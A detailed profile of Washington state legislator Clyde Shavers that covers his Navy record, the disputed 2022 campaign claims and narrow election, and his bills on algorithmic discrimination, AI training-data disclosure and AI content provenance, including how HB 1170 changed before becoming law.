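# Clyde Shavers: career and path to AI legislation

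## Navy service, law school and the 2022 election

Clyde Shavers is a Democratic member of the Washington State House of Representatives. He has represented the 10th Legislative District, a mix of islands and mainland north of Seattle, since January 2023. Voters re-elected him in 2024, and he ran for another term in 2026. He served in the Navy and attended Yale Law School before entering politics. Since 2024 he has introduced several bills on artificial intelligence (AI), one of which became law.

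### How the Washington Legislature works

Each of Washington's 49 legislative districts elects one senator to a four-year term and two representatives to two-year terms. Voters fill the two House seats, Position 1 and Position 2, in separate contests. Shavers holds Position 1, which is up for election every even-numbered year.

The Washington State Legislature works in a two-year cycle called the biennium. Its regular sessions open on the second Monday of January and last 105 days in odd-numbered years and 60 days in even-numbered ones. The governor can also call special sessions of up to 30 days. According to the Legislature's guide to the process, a bill that stalls in the first year goes back to the chamber where it began, and members can take it up again the next year. If it has not passed when the biennium ends, its supporters have to start over with a new bill.

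Every bill has a prime sponsor, the legislator who introduces it and leads the work on it. Other legislators can add their names as co-sponsors. Leaders of the chamber send the bill to a committee that handles its subject. The committee's chair does not have to schedule a hearing, and many bills never get one. If there is a hearing, members of the public testify. The committee later meets in what it calls an executive session to decide what to recommend. It can pass the bill as written, amend it, or offer a substitute bill, a rewritten version that replaces the original. A bill that needs state money or raises revenue must also go through a fiscal committee.

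The bill then goes to the Rules Committee, which chooses the bills that reach the floor. The committee can take no action, so a bill may fail there without anyone voting against it. On the floor, members debate and amend the bill at second reading and take the final roll-call vote at third reading. The other chamber then repeats the whole sequence. If it changes the text, the first chamber has to accept the changes or negotiate. The governor can sign the bill, veto all or part of it, or let it become law without a signature. Both chambers also agree on cut-off dates for these stages, and many bills fail because they miss one.

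### The 10th District

The district covers all of Island County, which is mainly Whidbey and Camano islands, and parts of Skagit and Snohomish counties. Before the 2022 election, it gained much of Arlington and lost communities north of the city, according to *Gilday in 10th, Cortes in 38th House districts* (2022), an editorial in Everett's Daily Herald. Oak Harbor, where Shavers lives, has a large naval air station, and voters there give some weight to military service.

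Republicans once reliably held all three of the district's seats. Democrat Dave Paul took one House seat in 2018, and Republican Greg Gilday won the other in 2020 by only 891 votes. Going into 2022, the 10th had a Republican senator and was the only district in the state whose two House members came from different parties. Reporters and both parties called it a swing district because either side could plausibly win it. The label fits 2022 better than 2024, when Shavers beat his Republican opponent, Carrie Kennedy, by 53.2 percent to 46.6 percent, according to the Washington Secretary of State's *November 5, 2024 General Election Results* (2024).

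### The Navy

During the 2022 campaign, the Navy released files on Shavers's military career to the Lynnwood Times, a local news outlet. The resulting article, *Naval records confirm Clyde Shavers lied about military experience* (2022), gives the most exact dates for that career. Its headline is an accusation, but the dates come from the Navy's files.

Shavers entered the U.S. Naval Academy in Annapolis on July 1, 2009, and finished there on July 1, 2013. He then trained for the Navy's nuclear program, first at Nuclear Power School in Charleston, South Carolina, from July 2013 to February 2014, and then until August 2015 at a Nuclear Power Training Unit in Ballston Spa, New York, where students learn to run a working reactor. He moved into public affairs, the branch of the Navy that deals with the press and the public, and did not serve on a submarine.

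He later studied at the Naval War College and served in two postings that he often cites, one with U.S. Naval Forces Central Command and the 5th Fleet, which cover the Middle East from Bahrain, and the other with Destroyer Squadron 7 in Southeast Asia. He ended his service in the Navy Reserve, and the Navy honorably discharged him as a lieutenant on September 30, 2021. His decorations include two Navy and Marine Corps Commendation Medals.

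His official Washington House Democrats *Biography* credits him with eight years in the Navy. That is consistent with his service from July 2013 to September 2021 if reserve time counts. The length of his active duty is less clear because the Lynnwood Times gave no date for his move to the reserve. The South Whidbey Record reported in early 2022 that he enrolled at Yale after active duty. A law degree normally takes three years and he finished in 2022, so his full-time service probably ended around 2019. He has also said that he was on military duty in Bahrain in January 2021, which would have been reserve duty during law school if this timeline is right.

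The same South Whidbey Record article described him as "now a reservist," but the Navy's files, which are the more reliable source, list a discharge date months earlier.

### Yale and Whidbey Island

Shavers graduated from Yale Law School in the spring of 2022. The Daily Herald reported that he graduated in May, while a Yale official told the Lynnwood Times that he received the degree in June. He concentrated on environmental law and worked with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a national environmental group, on legal questions about contaminated drinking water, clean-fuel vehicles, deforestation and regenerative agriculture. He also founded a student group, the Yale Coalition to End Homelessness.

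Before the election, Shavers had worked at only one law firm, Perkins Coie in Seattle, as a summer associate, a temporary position for law students. In October 2022, he said the firm had hired him to return as an associate in privacy and data security law, and that he planned to take the bar exam the following year. How much he would work there depended on whether he won the election.

He moved to Oak Harbor in April 2021 and took up nonprofit work in the district. His official biography lists him on the boards of Skagit Friendship House, which serves homeless and low-income people in Mount Vernon, and Goosefoot, which works on affordable housing on South Whidbey. The South Whidbey Record reported in early 2022 that he was on the board of the Whidbey Veterans Resource Center and volunteered with Friendship House and Goosefoot, so he may have joined their boards later.

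### The race against Greg Gilday

Gilday, the first-term incumbent, was an attorney and real estate broker from Camano Island. Shavers had never run for office. He announced his candidacy in early 2022 with a promise to work across party lines, and said political polarization back home had troubled him while he served abroad.

The two men differed most clearly on abortion. In The Daily Herald's *In Whidbey swing district, Democratic challenger aims to repeat primary win*, Shavers called himself "the only pro-choice candidate" for the seat. Gilday described himself as pro-life and said he would oppose any abortion bill that did not go to the voters. On taxes, Gilday wanted a lower sales tax and less spending, while Shavers wanted relief for low- and middle-income families and said he was not looking for new revenue. Both thought the Legislature had made mistakes in its recent police bills.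 Gilday wanted officers to decide when to chase a suspect, and Shavers wanted more money for police departments, including for social workers and mental health experts. On housing, Gilday stressed local control, and Shavers proposed wider tax exemptions for nonprofits that build affordable homes.

The only reference to technology policy in that article is the privacy job waiting for Shavers at Perkins Coie. Gilday brought up the firm because of its ties to the Democratic Party. He also stressed that Shavers had only just arrived, saying, "I am local, he is not."

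Democrats held the House 57 to 41 and saw the seat as one of their best chances to expand their majority. Shavers's campaign had raised about $480,000 by early November, according to the Lynnwood Times, with nearly half coming from three Democratic Party committees. The Chronicle, a newspaper in Centralia, reported campaign spending of about $473,000 for Shavers and $334,000 for Gilday. Outside groups spent more than $590,000. The largest outside spender was New Direction PAC, which backed Shavers and gets most of its money from Democratic and labor-union sources.

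Shavers and Gilday were the only candidates in the August 2 primary, and both advanced because Washington sends the top two finishers to November regardless of party. The primary did show that Shavers could win, as he led by 51.9 to 47.9 percent, a margin of about 2,000 votes, according to La Conner Weekly News' *Shavers tops Gilday in District 10 state rep race* (2022).

### The dispute over his record

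A week before the November election, reporters looked into Shavers's claims that he had been a nuclear submarine officer and that he was an attorney. His father had raised the matter in a letter to Gilday's campaign, which forwarded the letter to reporters.

In February 2022, Shavers' campaign stated on its website that for more than eight years "he served as a nuclear submarine officer and public affairs officer." The campaign repeated the statement in a mailer before the primary and left it out of later ones, according to The Daily Herald's *Candidate's father alleges son lied, including about military service* (2022). On August 23, Shavers told the paper's editorial board that he had been a nuclear submarine officer "for a couple of years." An archived copy of the website from October 16, described in Lynnwood Times' *BOMBSHELL* (2022), still had the old wording. By October 30, the campaign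 had changed it to say that he "was commissioned into the nuclear submarine community" and moved to public affairs in 2015. A campaign representative told KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, that the change was meant to prevent further confusion.

According to the Lynnwood Times, the Navy's files list Shavers in the nuclear program only as a student and include no reason for his never qualifying as a submarine officer.

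According to his spokesperson in KING 5's *Everett newspaper rescinds candidate endorsement after discovering 'misrepresentations'*, the Navy commissioned Shavers into the submarine community when he left the Academy. He finished Nuclear Power School in 2014. Near the end of reactor training in 2015, after "facing challenges" and already assigned to a submarine, he decided he was not a good fit and arranged a transfer. Shavers did not tell the Herald whether he had graduated from the reactor training. He insisted that he had never claimed to have deployed on a submarine, only to have been commissioned as a nuclear submarine officer.

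That defense doesn't fully address the claim on his website that he "served as" a submarine officer, which a voter would reasonably take to mean that he worked on submarines. A retired Navy submariner who had supported Shavers early on told Cascade PBS reporter O'Sullivan, in *WA candidate accused of inflating military service by own father*, that he got that impression from meeting the candidate. He began to have doubts when he saw no photograph of Shavers wearing dolphins, the insignia that sailors earn by qualifying for submarine duty.

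Shavers's campaign materials said he had been a submarine officer, but the evidence that he claimed to have served aboard a submarine is thinner. The Herald's editorial board wrote that he had told it so in a conversation. Shavers denied ever saying this, and the paper's news story quotes only the "couple of years" remark from the August interview.

In January 2022, Shavers listed his occupation as attorney with Perkins Coie on the personal financial disclosure that candidates file with Washington's Public Disclosure Commission. He had not passed the bar exam, which is required to practice law. His spokesperson told KING 5 that he had tried to enter "lawyer" but that the online form offered only "attorney-lawyer." The spokesperson used "lawyer" for someone who has graduated from law school and "attorney" for someone who has also passed the bar. The campaign maintained that he had never presented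 himself as a working attorney.

I doubt many readers would draw that line between the two words, and it would not rescue the form if they did.

By the Herald's dates, Shavers filed the form in January and graduated in May, so he was still a student when he filed it. A commission spokesperson told the Herald that filers can choose "other" and type in a description such as "intern" or "law clerk." The word "attorney" also appeared in a campaign mailer, reproduced by the Lynnwood Times, that described Shavers coming home from the Navy to a new fight, "protecting our environment as an attorney."

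The Daily Herald endorsed Shavers on September 20, but its editorial board withdrew the endorsement on November 1 and backed Gilday. In *Herald now endorses Gilday for 10th District House seat* (2022), the board cited "two serious misrepresentations," one about the submarine and one about the law, and wrote that Shavers had violated the trust voters place in candidates.

Shavers at first called the letter inaccurate and "all about politics." Late on November 3, he apologized on his website "to any supporter who felt misled" by his statements about his service record and wrote that misleading them "was never my intention" (Allison, 2022, *Shavers apologizes ‘to any supporter who felt misled’*, The Herald). He did not concede that any particular statement had been false.

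Democratic leaders criticized Shavers but kept supporting him. Joe Fitzgibbon, who chaired the House Democrats' campaign committee, told O'Sullivan that Shavers had been "insufficiently clear" about several parts of his experience. Gilday's consultant said Shavers should quit the race.

When Shavers sought The Daily Herald's endorsement again in 2024, he told the board he did not believe he had misrepresented his record. The board credited his work in the House but endorsed one of his Republican challengers. Its endorsement, *Elect Gallardo-Van Ornam to 10th LD House seat* (2024), described the 2022 statement as a "semi-apology."

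### A margin of 211 votes

Shavers led by about five percentage points on election night, November 8, but his lead shrank as counties counted the remaining ballots. He was 15 votes behind by the following Monday. By Thursday he led again by 221 votes, according to Whidbey News-Times' *Shavers leads Gilday in vote count* (2022). The counties certified their totals on November 29, and the breakdown below comes from the Washington Secretary of State's *November 8, 2022 General Election Results* (2022).

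| County | Shavers | Gilday | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island | 22,869 (53.6%) | 19,758 (46.3%) | Shavers by 3,111 |
| Skagit (part) | 5,322 (56.6%) | 4,072 (43.3%) | Shavers by 1,250 |
| Snohomish (part) | 9,184 (40.7%) | 13,334 (59.1%) | Gilday by 4,150 |
| Whole district | 37,375 (50.07%) | 37,164 (49.79%) | Shavers by 211 |

Gilday accepted the result but argued that he would have won if the story about Shavers's record had broken a week earlier. He said some voters had contacted him afterward to ask whether they could change their ballots. Washington votes by mail, and roughly a third of the district's voters had already returned their ballots by the evening of the apology. If 106 people had switched from Shavers to Gilday, the outcome would have been reversed, so Gilday could be right, but nobody has shown that he is. The Daily Herald's *Shavers wins by narrow margin as Dems flip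 seat in 10th District* (2022) called the effect of the controversy unclear and noted that both sides had also flooded the district with mail about abortion and Shavers's newcomer status.

State law requires a machine recount when two candidates finish less than 2,000 votes and less than half a percentage point apart. The Daily Herald's *Recount confirms Clyde Shavers win in 10th Legislative District* (2022) reports that the recount found five more votes for Shavers in Island County and no changes elsewhere. Officials certified the final margin of 216 votes on December 13. The win increased the Democratic majority from 57 seats to 58, and Shavers took office on January 9, 2023.

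## First term, 2023 to 2024: committees, early bills and the AI Task Force

AI first appeared in a headline in Shavers's newsletters to constituents in late 2023, as he prepared for his second session. Earlier headlines had mostly been about veterans, local budgets, reproductive rights and the environment.

### Committee seats

Shavers became vice chair of the House Education Committee, which handles bills on K-12 public schools. He also joined the Capital Budget Committee, which works on state spending for construction, repairs and other long-term projects. His third committee was the Innovation, Community and Economic Development, and Veterans Committee. By 2025 its name had changed to the Technology, Economic Development, and Veterans Committee, the name used in the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force's *Interim Report* (2025).

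His Washington House Democrats biography still listed all three seats in July 2026, but it used the third committee's old name. Staff may not have updated the list since his first term, so it is weak evidence that he kept all three seats in the 2025–26 biennium.

### Schools, elections and fusion energy

By the sixth week of the 2023 session, Shavers had submitted 12 bills and offered three amendments, according to the Washington House Democrats. That spring the Senate passed two of his bills, House Bills 1458 and 1499, and sent them to the governor.

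One of his early laws created the Purple Star Award for schools that support military families, a large group in a district with a naval air station. Another, House Bill 2236 from the 2024 session, set up a high school program in allied health professions, such as medical assistant and laboratory technician. The House passed it 97 to 0, and the Washington House Democrats announced near the end of the session that it was going to the governor.

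Shavers also sponsored a bill to give voters more help in languages other than English. It passed the House 83 to 13 and moved to the Senate. It probably did not become law, since Northwest Asian Weekly's *Washington State Representative Clyde Shavers*, a favorable profile from late in his first term, covers his work for Asian American and immigrant communities at length but does not mention the bill.

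According to the same profile, he played a central part in passing Washington's first major bill on fusion, a still-experimental way of producing energy by joining atomic nuclei. The profile also says he sponsored seven bills and co-sponsored more than 30 during the term. The seven can't be all the bills he introduced, since he submitted 12 in the first weeks of 2023 alone. The figure may come from a 2024 newsletter in which he told constituents that seven bills had cleared House committees so far.

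### Why he took up AI

On December 14, 2023, Shavers filed House Bill 1951 for the coming session. He was the prime sponsor, and six other Democrats co-sponsored it. The bill dealt with algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified unequal treatment caused by an automated system's output.

Shavers explained his interest in an interview for the South Whidbey Record's *Oak Harbor Rep. seeks to regulate Artificial Intelligence in Washington Legislature* (2024). He gave the example of an employer who uses AI to screen thousands of job applications. If the algorithm favors one type of background, the selection will be biased.

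Shavers said that growing up with the internet and social media had taught him that technology "can really affect entire generations, good and bad." As vice chair of the Education Committee, he saw elementary, middle and high schools using ChatGPT. He expected AI to be "one of the most significant transformations in technology in recent history" and thought legislators had to move quickly to understand it. He also said he did not want to hold back the region's AI companies. He did not connect his interest in AI to the Navy or to his legal training.

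The article credits him with two more measures from that session. House Joint Memorial 4005, a message to the president and Congress, affirmed Washington's commitment to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that the Biden White House published in 2022. The Legislature also unanimously passed House Bill 1999, which extended the state's laws on child sexual abuse material to fabricated images, including AI-generated ones. But the state attorney general's office named Representative Tina Orwall as the bill's sponsor in its *Inaugural Report of the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024), so Shavers was at most a co-sponsor.

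### What House Bill 1951 would have required

The bill covered AI tools that make "consequential decisions" about people or are a controlling factor in making them. These included decisions about hiring, pay, firing, school admissions, housing, utilities, health care, loans, criminal sentencing and voting. The bill placed duties on developers, who design or produce the tools, and on deployers, who use them to make the decisions. Either could be a company, a person or a government agency.

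Suppose a software company sold an employer a program for ranking job applicants. Under the text of the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1951* (2023), the software company would have had to:

- tell the employer what the program was for, what its known limitations were, what types of data had gone into training it and how the company had tested it;
- publish a summary of the decision tools it offered and how it managed the risk of discrimination;
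- complete an impact assessment by January 1, 2025, and every year after that, covering the program's purpose, the personal data it processed, the foreseeable risks of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce them.

The employer would have had to write its own yearly assessment, recording whether it was using the program as the developer intended, what safeguards it had in place and how a person would use or monitor the program. The developer and the employer would both have had to write new assessments after any significant update. The attorney general, but not the public, could have asked to see them. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees would not have had to write them.

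The bill would also have banned deployers from using a tool that resulted in algorithmic discrimination, with no exception for small employers. The ban depended on the tool's effect, so a rejected applicant would not have had to show that the employer meant to discriminate.

Only the attorney general could have acted on a missing or inadequate assessment, and only after giving the company 45 days to fix the problem. A violation of the ban, however, would have counted as an unfair practice under the Washington Law Against Discrimination. That law lets an injured person sue, according to the Washington House of Representatives Office of Program Research's *HB 1951* (2024).

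### Why it stalled

The House Consumer Protection and Business Committee held a hearing on HB 1951 on January 19, 2024. Some of the opposition came from people who wanted a stronger bill. In *Washingtonians Deserve Better Than HB 1951*, Scherer (2024) called the bill "one of the weakest" of its kind in the country and objected that it did not give workers or consumers notice or an explanation. He led the workers' rights project at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Pincus, a technologist who had served on a state workgroup on automated decisions in 2021, accepted in *Testimony opposing Washington HB 1951, weak algorithmic discrimination legislation* that the bill was well intended but wrote that it "looks like it was written by tech lobbyists."

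Scherer's objection is serious. The right to sue does little for an applicant who never learns that software ranked her, and she could not have learned it from the confidential assessments. The phrase "controlling factor" was also weak, because an employer could have argued that the program only advised a human manager. Colorado passed a similar law that May with a broader test, under which a tool only had to be a "substantial factor" in the decision. The Colorado law also let people correct wrong data and appeal.

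Others thought the bill went too far, or at least too fast. PIA Washington, an association of insurance agents, described it as "an ambitious proposal with much opposition" and reported that legislators shelved it in favor of Senate Bill 5838, which set up a task force to study AI first. LegiScan's *WA HB1951* (2024) lists no action after the January hearing, and the bill expired at the end of the biennium.

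### The AI Task Force

Attorney General Bob Ferguson proposed the AI Task Force with Democratic Senator Joe Nguyen and Republican Representative Travis Couture. The House and Senate argued briefly over how many seats private industry should have. The final vote was 30 to 19, according to Seattle Medium's *Legislature Adopts Ferguson’s Proposal To Launch Artificial Intelligence Task Force*. Governor Jay Inslee signed the bill on March 18, 2024.

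The task force had 19 members. Each party had one seat per chamber, and Shavers took the one for House Democrats. The attorney general chose the other 15 from state agencies, academia, business, organized labor, law enforcement and community groups. They included a Microsoft policy director, the technology policy director of the ACLU of Washington and Redmond's chief of police.

The law required the task force to identify high-risk uses of AI, propose guiding principles and say what limits should apply to governments and companies. The task force also had to study training data, civil liberties, AI in employment decisions, copies of people's voices and likenesses, and ways for the state to encourage AI businesses.

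Part of the list closely follows House Bill 1951. The passage on algorithmic discrimination names the same protected groups in the same order, and the passage on transparency has almost the same wording as Shavers's definition of "ethical artificial intelligence." The wording may come from his bill, or both bills may have taken it from an earlier document. The task force was to study the problem that Shavers had tried to address through legislation.

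Shavers joined the task force's subcommittees on ethical AI and governance and on industry, innovation, climate and energy. He was not on the six-person leadership committee that members elected in October 2024, whose two legislators were Nguyen and Couture. The ethical AI subcommittee later merged its work with that of the consumer protection subcommittee, whose co-chairs came from Microsoft, Salesforce, the Washington Retail Association, the ACLU and the state's technology agency. Together, Shavers's two subcommittees drafted four of the eight recommendations in the 2025 report, on ethical principles, training data, governance and grants. Because the subcommittees worked as groups, his own contribution is hard to identify.

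In its first report, in December 2024, the task force made a single recommendation, which was to remove House Bill 1999's condition that fabricated sexual images of children were covered only if the child was identifiable. It wanted this change because the condition made the law harder to enforce and because fabricated images were already making it harder for police to find real victims.

The second report came out in December 2025. The table shows the vote on each recommendation and its status as of August 2026. This information comes from *Washington State AI Task Force Final Report* (Brewer, 2026), a lobbyist's update for PIA Washington.

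| Recommendation | Yes | No | Result by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt federal principles for trustworthy AI | 13 | 1 | No bill |
| Make developers publish information on training data | 14 | 1 | House Bill 1168 stalled |
| Require risk management for high-risk AI | 13 | 0 | House Bill 2157 and Senate Bill 6284 stalled |
| Invest in science and technology education | 14 | 0 | No bill |
| Require clinicians to make decisions to deny care | 15 | 0 | Law |
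| Write guidelines for AI in the workplace | 13 | 0 | Amendment rejected |
| Make police disclose their use of AI | 11 | 3 | Law, for license plate readers only |
| Create a grant program for AI innovation | 14 | 0 | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate |

The remaining members abstained or missed the meeting. The police recommendation drew the most opposition, and the ACLU's representative voted against it, GeekWire reported.

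Of the task force's recommendations, the one on training data overlaps most with Shavers's legislation. It would require developers to disclose where their data came from, how much they used, how they prepared it and how well it represented different groups, but would let them withhold trade secrets. House Bill 1168, his bill on the subject, was already before the Legislature when the task force voted in September 2025.

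On April 24, 2026, the task force adopted two more recommendations, for a permanent advisory body on AI and for rules on companion chatbots, which went into its final report on July 1. In its announcement, the Washington State Attorney General's Office (2026) said that the Legislature had enacted four of the 11 recommendations in whole or in part. That count is a little generous, because legislators had already passed a chatbot law when the task force voted to recommend one. House Bill 1170, the Shavers AI bill that became law, was not a task force recommendation, as Brewer points out.

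### Re-election in 2024

Shavers faced two Republicans in the August 2024 primary, Carrie Kennedy and Yvonne Gallardo-Van Ornam. The Daily Herald had endorsed Gallardo-Van Ornam. Shavers won 52.3 percent of the vote, Kennedy 26.4 percent and Gallardo-Van Ornam 21.1 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Clyde Shavers*.

In November he beat Kennedy by 47,473 votes to 41,578, a margin of 5,895. Two years earlier he had won by just over 200. His campaign spent about $401,000 in 2024, down from $513,000 in 2022.

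## The AI transparency bills, 2025 to 2026

On January 6, 2025, a week before the new session opened, Shavers filed two bills on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, video or audio resembling the data they learned from. House Bill 1168 would have made developers describe that data. House Bill 1170 was meant to inform people when AI had made or altered content. The new bills mostly required companies to disclose information, whereas his failed 2024 bill would have banned algorithmic discrimination.

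Shavers took both ideas from California laws enacted the previous September, AB 2013 on training data and SB 942 on labeling. He worked on the bills with the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, and Cindy Ryu, the Democrat who chaired the House technology committee. At the bills' first hearing, on January 17, he said they would "ensure consistency and clarity for developers operating across state lines," according to the Transparency Coalition's *Two AI transparency bills get first hearing in Washington legislature* (2025). If the two states had the same rules, a company that already followed California's would have little extra to do in Washington.

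### House Bill 1168 and training data

Under the original text of the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1168* (2025), the developer of a generative AI system would have had to post a summary of its training data online. The summary had to cover:

- who owned the data or where it came from, how much there was, what type it was and how it served the system's purpose;
- whether copyright, trademark or patent protected any of it, and whether the developer had bought or licensed it;
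- whether it included personal information or aggregate information about consumers;
- how the developer had cleaned or changed it, and why;
- when the developer had collected it and first used it, and whether the developer had also used synthetic data, which is artificial data that resembles real data.

Summaries would have been due by January 1, 2026, for any system released since the start of 2022, and each substantial update would have needed a new one. The bill exempted systems used only for security, flying aircraft or federal defense work. The attorney general could have sought $5,000 for each day of violation.

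According to Richmond's *AI bills aim at transparency, protection of intellectual property*, one aim was to help people find out whether a company had used their work without permission. But under the bill, a photographer might have learned only that a developer had used a certain collection of images, not whether it included her own pictures.

On January 28 the technology committee voted 8 to 5 for a substitute bill that no longer required developers to say whether their data included copyrighted material. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1168* (2025), the substitute also gave developers 45 days to fix a violation before the attorney general could sue, and exempted companies that only used someone else's AI system without substantially modifying it.

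The main dispute was over trade secrets. Rose Feliciano of TechNet, a network of technology executives, said the bill did nothing to protect them. Republican Joshua Penner proposed a version that did, but the committee voted it down after Democrat Shelley Kloba called the protection a "loophole" that would let companies hide whatever they liked. Supporters argued that many AI models use the same datasets and differ in how their makers use them, so a list of sources would reveal little. Stang reports in *Washington lawmakers weigh new artificial intelligence regulations* that Jai Jaisimha, the Transparency Coalition's founder, held up a pack of gum at the hearing and said citizens knew more about the gum than about AI models.

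Kloba had a point about the loophole, but Penner's side later got some support from the AI Task Force, whose December 2025 recommendation on training data let developers withhold trade secrets.

Opponents had also asked the Legislature to wait for the task force. Ryu refused, saying, "I have every intention of passing this bill." The task force later made its recommendation, but the bill still did not pass. LegiList's *HB 1168* shows no action after January 12, 2026, when the House sent the bill back to the technology committee for the new session, the last of the biennium.

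### House Bill 1170 in 2025

The original version of Washington State's *House Bill 1170* (2025) imposed three main duties on each company whose generative AI system had more than one million monthly visitors or users.

The company had to put a latent disclosure, a marker that people can't see or hear, in every image, video or audio file its system created. The marker had to contain the company's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. The company also had to offer users a manifest disclosure, a notice that anyone could easily see or hear. It had to provide a free detection tool where people could upload or link to a file to check whether the company's system had made or altered it.

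At the January hearing, Shavers said the bill "goes back to transparency, to discern what is real and what isn't." Tom Kemp, who had proposed and helped draft California's SB 942, testified for the bill at Shavers's request. Five groups testified against it, including TechNet, the Washington Retail Association and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1170* (2025), the committee approved a substitute on January 28 that exempted government agencies and tribes and added the same 45-day period for fixing violations. The vote was again 8 to 5.

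The bill reached the Rules Committee on January 31 and stayed there until the next session, according to FastDemocracy's *Informing users when content is developed or modified by artificial intelligence*. By late March, Shavers was saying that neither bill would pass that year. In Whidbey News-Times' *Future of AI bills uncertain* (2025), he blamed the technology's newness and said many people did not fully understand the harm it could do. That explanation leaves out opposition from business groups, which understood the bills well enough to object to particular definitions.

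### The second substitute and the House vote

Shavers presented both bills to task force members in July 2025. Transparency Coalition's *Washington State AI Task Force works on getting transparency and disclosure right* (2025) describes suggestions from Ryan Harkins, a Microsoft policy director on the task force. He wanted the bill to require a "provenance detection tool," which can read information about where content came from directly from a file, because software that guesses whether AI made something is often wrong. He also thought disclosures should be "difficult to remove or recoverable" instead of permanent, and that people should be able to add their own names to their work.

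All three ideas appeared in the second substitute in January 2026, two of them in nearly his words.

Shavers told the same meeting that the threshold was one million users in Washington, so the bills would affect companies like OpenAI, Meta and Google. But House Bill 1168 had no user threshold, and House Bill 1170 set a threshold of one million users without specifying where they had to be.

The second substitute dropped the user count and covered companies that had used a certain amount of computing power to train a model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also removed the 45-day period for fixing violations, allowed only the attorney general to sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act, and moved the start date to January 1, 2028. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1170* (2026) records a 7 to 4 committee vote for this version on January 16. The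 House Appropriations Committee approved it, 18 to 9, on February 2.

Republicans filed 20 amendments for the floor debate on February 13. The House adopted four and rejected twelve, and the sponsors withdrew the other four. One of Penner's rejected amendments to the Washington State Legislature's *2SHB 1170* (2026) would have suspended the duties until the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology published a final standard for hidden markers. An amendment by Representative Keaton would have required the attorney general to prove that workable disclosure methods existed before enforcing the disclosure rules.

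The bill passed the House 56 to 37. In Washington House Democrats' *House Passes Shavers’ bill on AI content notification*, Shavers made his fullest public case for it:

> "You have a right to know when you are seeing AI content."

He said that technology could now realistically imitate a face, a voice or a moment, and that when AI had made or changed something, "people deserve a clear notice. Every time." He also wanted to keep machine-made work from drowning out human artists. But the House bill did not guarantee that notice, because the person making an image could decline the visible label, and the hidden marker would help only people who checked for it.

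### The Senate's version

The Senate removed most of what Shavers had taken from California. Its Environment, Energy and Technology Committee struck the rules on the detection tool and latent disclosures, and the final text had no rule on manifest disclosures either. A shorter requirement to include provenance data replaced them.

| | Original, January 2025 | House version, February 2026 | Enacted law |
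|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over 1 million monthly visitors or users | Above a computing threshold, with over $500 million in revenue | Over 1 million monthly users |
| Hidden information | Company, system, date and identifier | Company, system, date and identifier | Enough to assess whether the company's system made or materially altered the content |
| Visible label | Company must offer it | Company must offer it | Not required |
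| Free detection tool | Required | Required | Not required |
| Who can sue | Attorney general and private parties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start date | 90 days after the session | January 1, 2028 | February 1, 2027 |

The technology industry went from opposing the bill to supporting it over the same days. Amy Harris of the Washington Technology Industry Association testified against the House version on February 20. A week later she and TechNet's Feliciano testified for the Senate committee's version, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026). Retailers moved from opposed to neutral. Washington Retail's *AI bills signed into law as Olympia’s focus on artificial intelligence grows* (2026) attributes this to negotiations with Shavers and other business groups. The timing suggests that the technology industry's support depended on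 dropping the detection tool and the detailed disclosures.

The Senate passed the bill 46 to 3 on March 4.

### The cities' objection

The Senate committee had also added a requirement that government agencies tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. The Association of Washington Cities had stayed out of the debate until then because nothing in the bill affected local governments. In *Action needed* (2026), the association called the new requirement an unfunded mandate and urged members to ask the House to reject the Senate's version.

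The House accepted that version 55 to 38 on March 11, and the duty is in the law. *March 2026 Privacy Points* (2026), a newsletter from the state's technology agency, WaTech, called the duty a "surprise addition." By April, the agency's privacy office had held a webinar to prepare public bodies for it, according to Ruckle's *April 2026 Privacy Points* (2026).

From February 2027, a city with a chatbot on its website will have to post a clear notice in plain language that the chatbot is a machine, even if that is obvious. A link to a separate page is enough, so the cost for most cities should be small. Cities also face less risk of enforcement than AI companies do, because the attorney general's powers cover only the chapter of state law that contains the companies' duties. The cities' duty is in a different chapter, which has no penalty of its own.

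The drafting looks hurried. The section on agencies refers to the start of the act for the definition of "artificial intelligence system," but that part defines "artificial intelligence," not the full phrase.

### What the law requires

Governor Bob Ferguson signed House Bill 1170 on March 24, 2026. He said he often looked at something on his phone and wondered, "Is that AI, or is it real?" Nickelsburg (2026) reported in *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors* that Ferguson had asked legislators to write the bill. That is probably a mix-up with the chatbot bill he signed the same day, which he had requested. Shavers had filed House Bill 1170 more than 14 months before the signing.

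The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026), as enacted, covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that has more than one million monthly users and that consumers in Washington can use for personal purposes. The users do not all have to be in Washington. Summit Law's *What Lawyers and AI Companies Need to Know About Washington's HB 1170* notes that the law does not specify how to count the users of a company with several products.

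Suppose a woman in Mount Vernon uses a popular AI image generator to make a picture of her street under water, and then posts it online. The law affects the picture in the following ways:

- **What the company must embed.** The file has to contain provenance data, either in the picture itself, as a watermark, or in its metadata, the descriptive information that comes with a file. The company does not have to include anything that identifies the woman.
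- **What it must offer her.** Nothing. It does not have to give her the option of a visible label.
- **What others must be able to check.** The data has to let a user assess whether the company's system made the picture. The company also has to use reasonable methods to make the data hard to remove or tamper with, and a common technical standard for watermarks or metadata is enough to meet this duty.

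A neighbor who sees the picture would still need software that can read the data. Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026) reported that companies must offer detection tools, but the Senate had removed that requirement. A company that used its own secret watermark would probably still have to give people a way to read it, because they could not assess anything without one. The law places no duty on the social media site where she posts the picture, so the site could remove the metadata without breaking this law.

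If she had used the system to add floodwater to a real photograph, the act would also require the data, as long as the change counted as a material alteration. Cropping, brightening or filtering the photograph would not count. The act lists minor edits like these but gives no examples of material ones, so companies will have to judge the cases in between.

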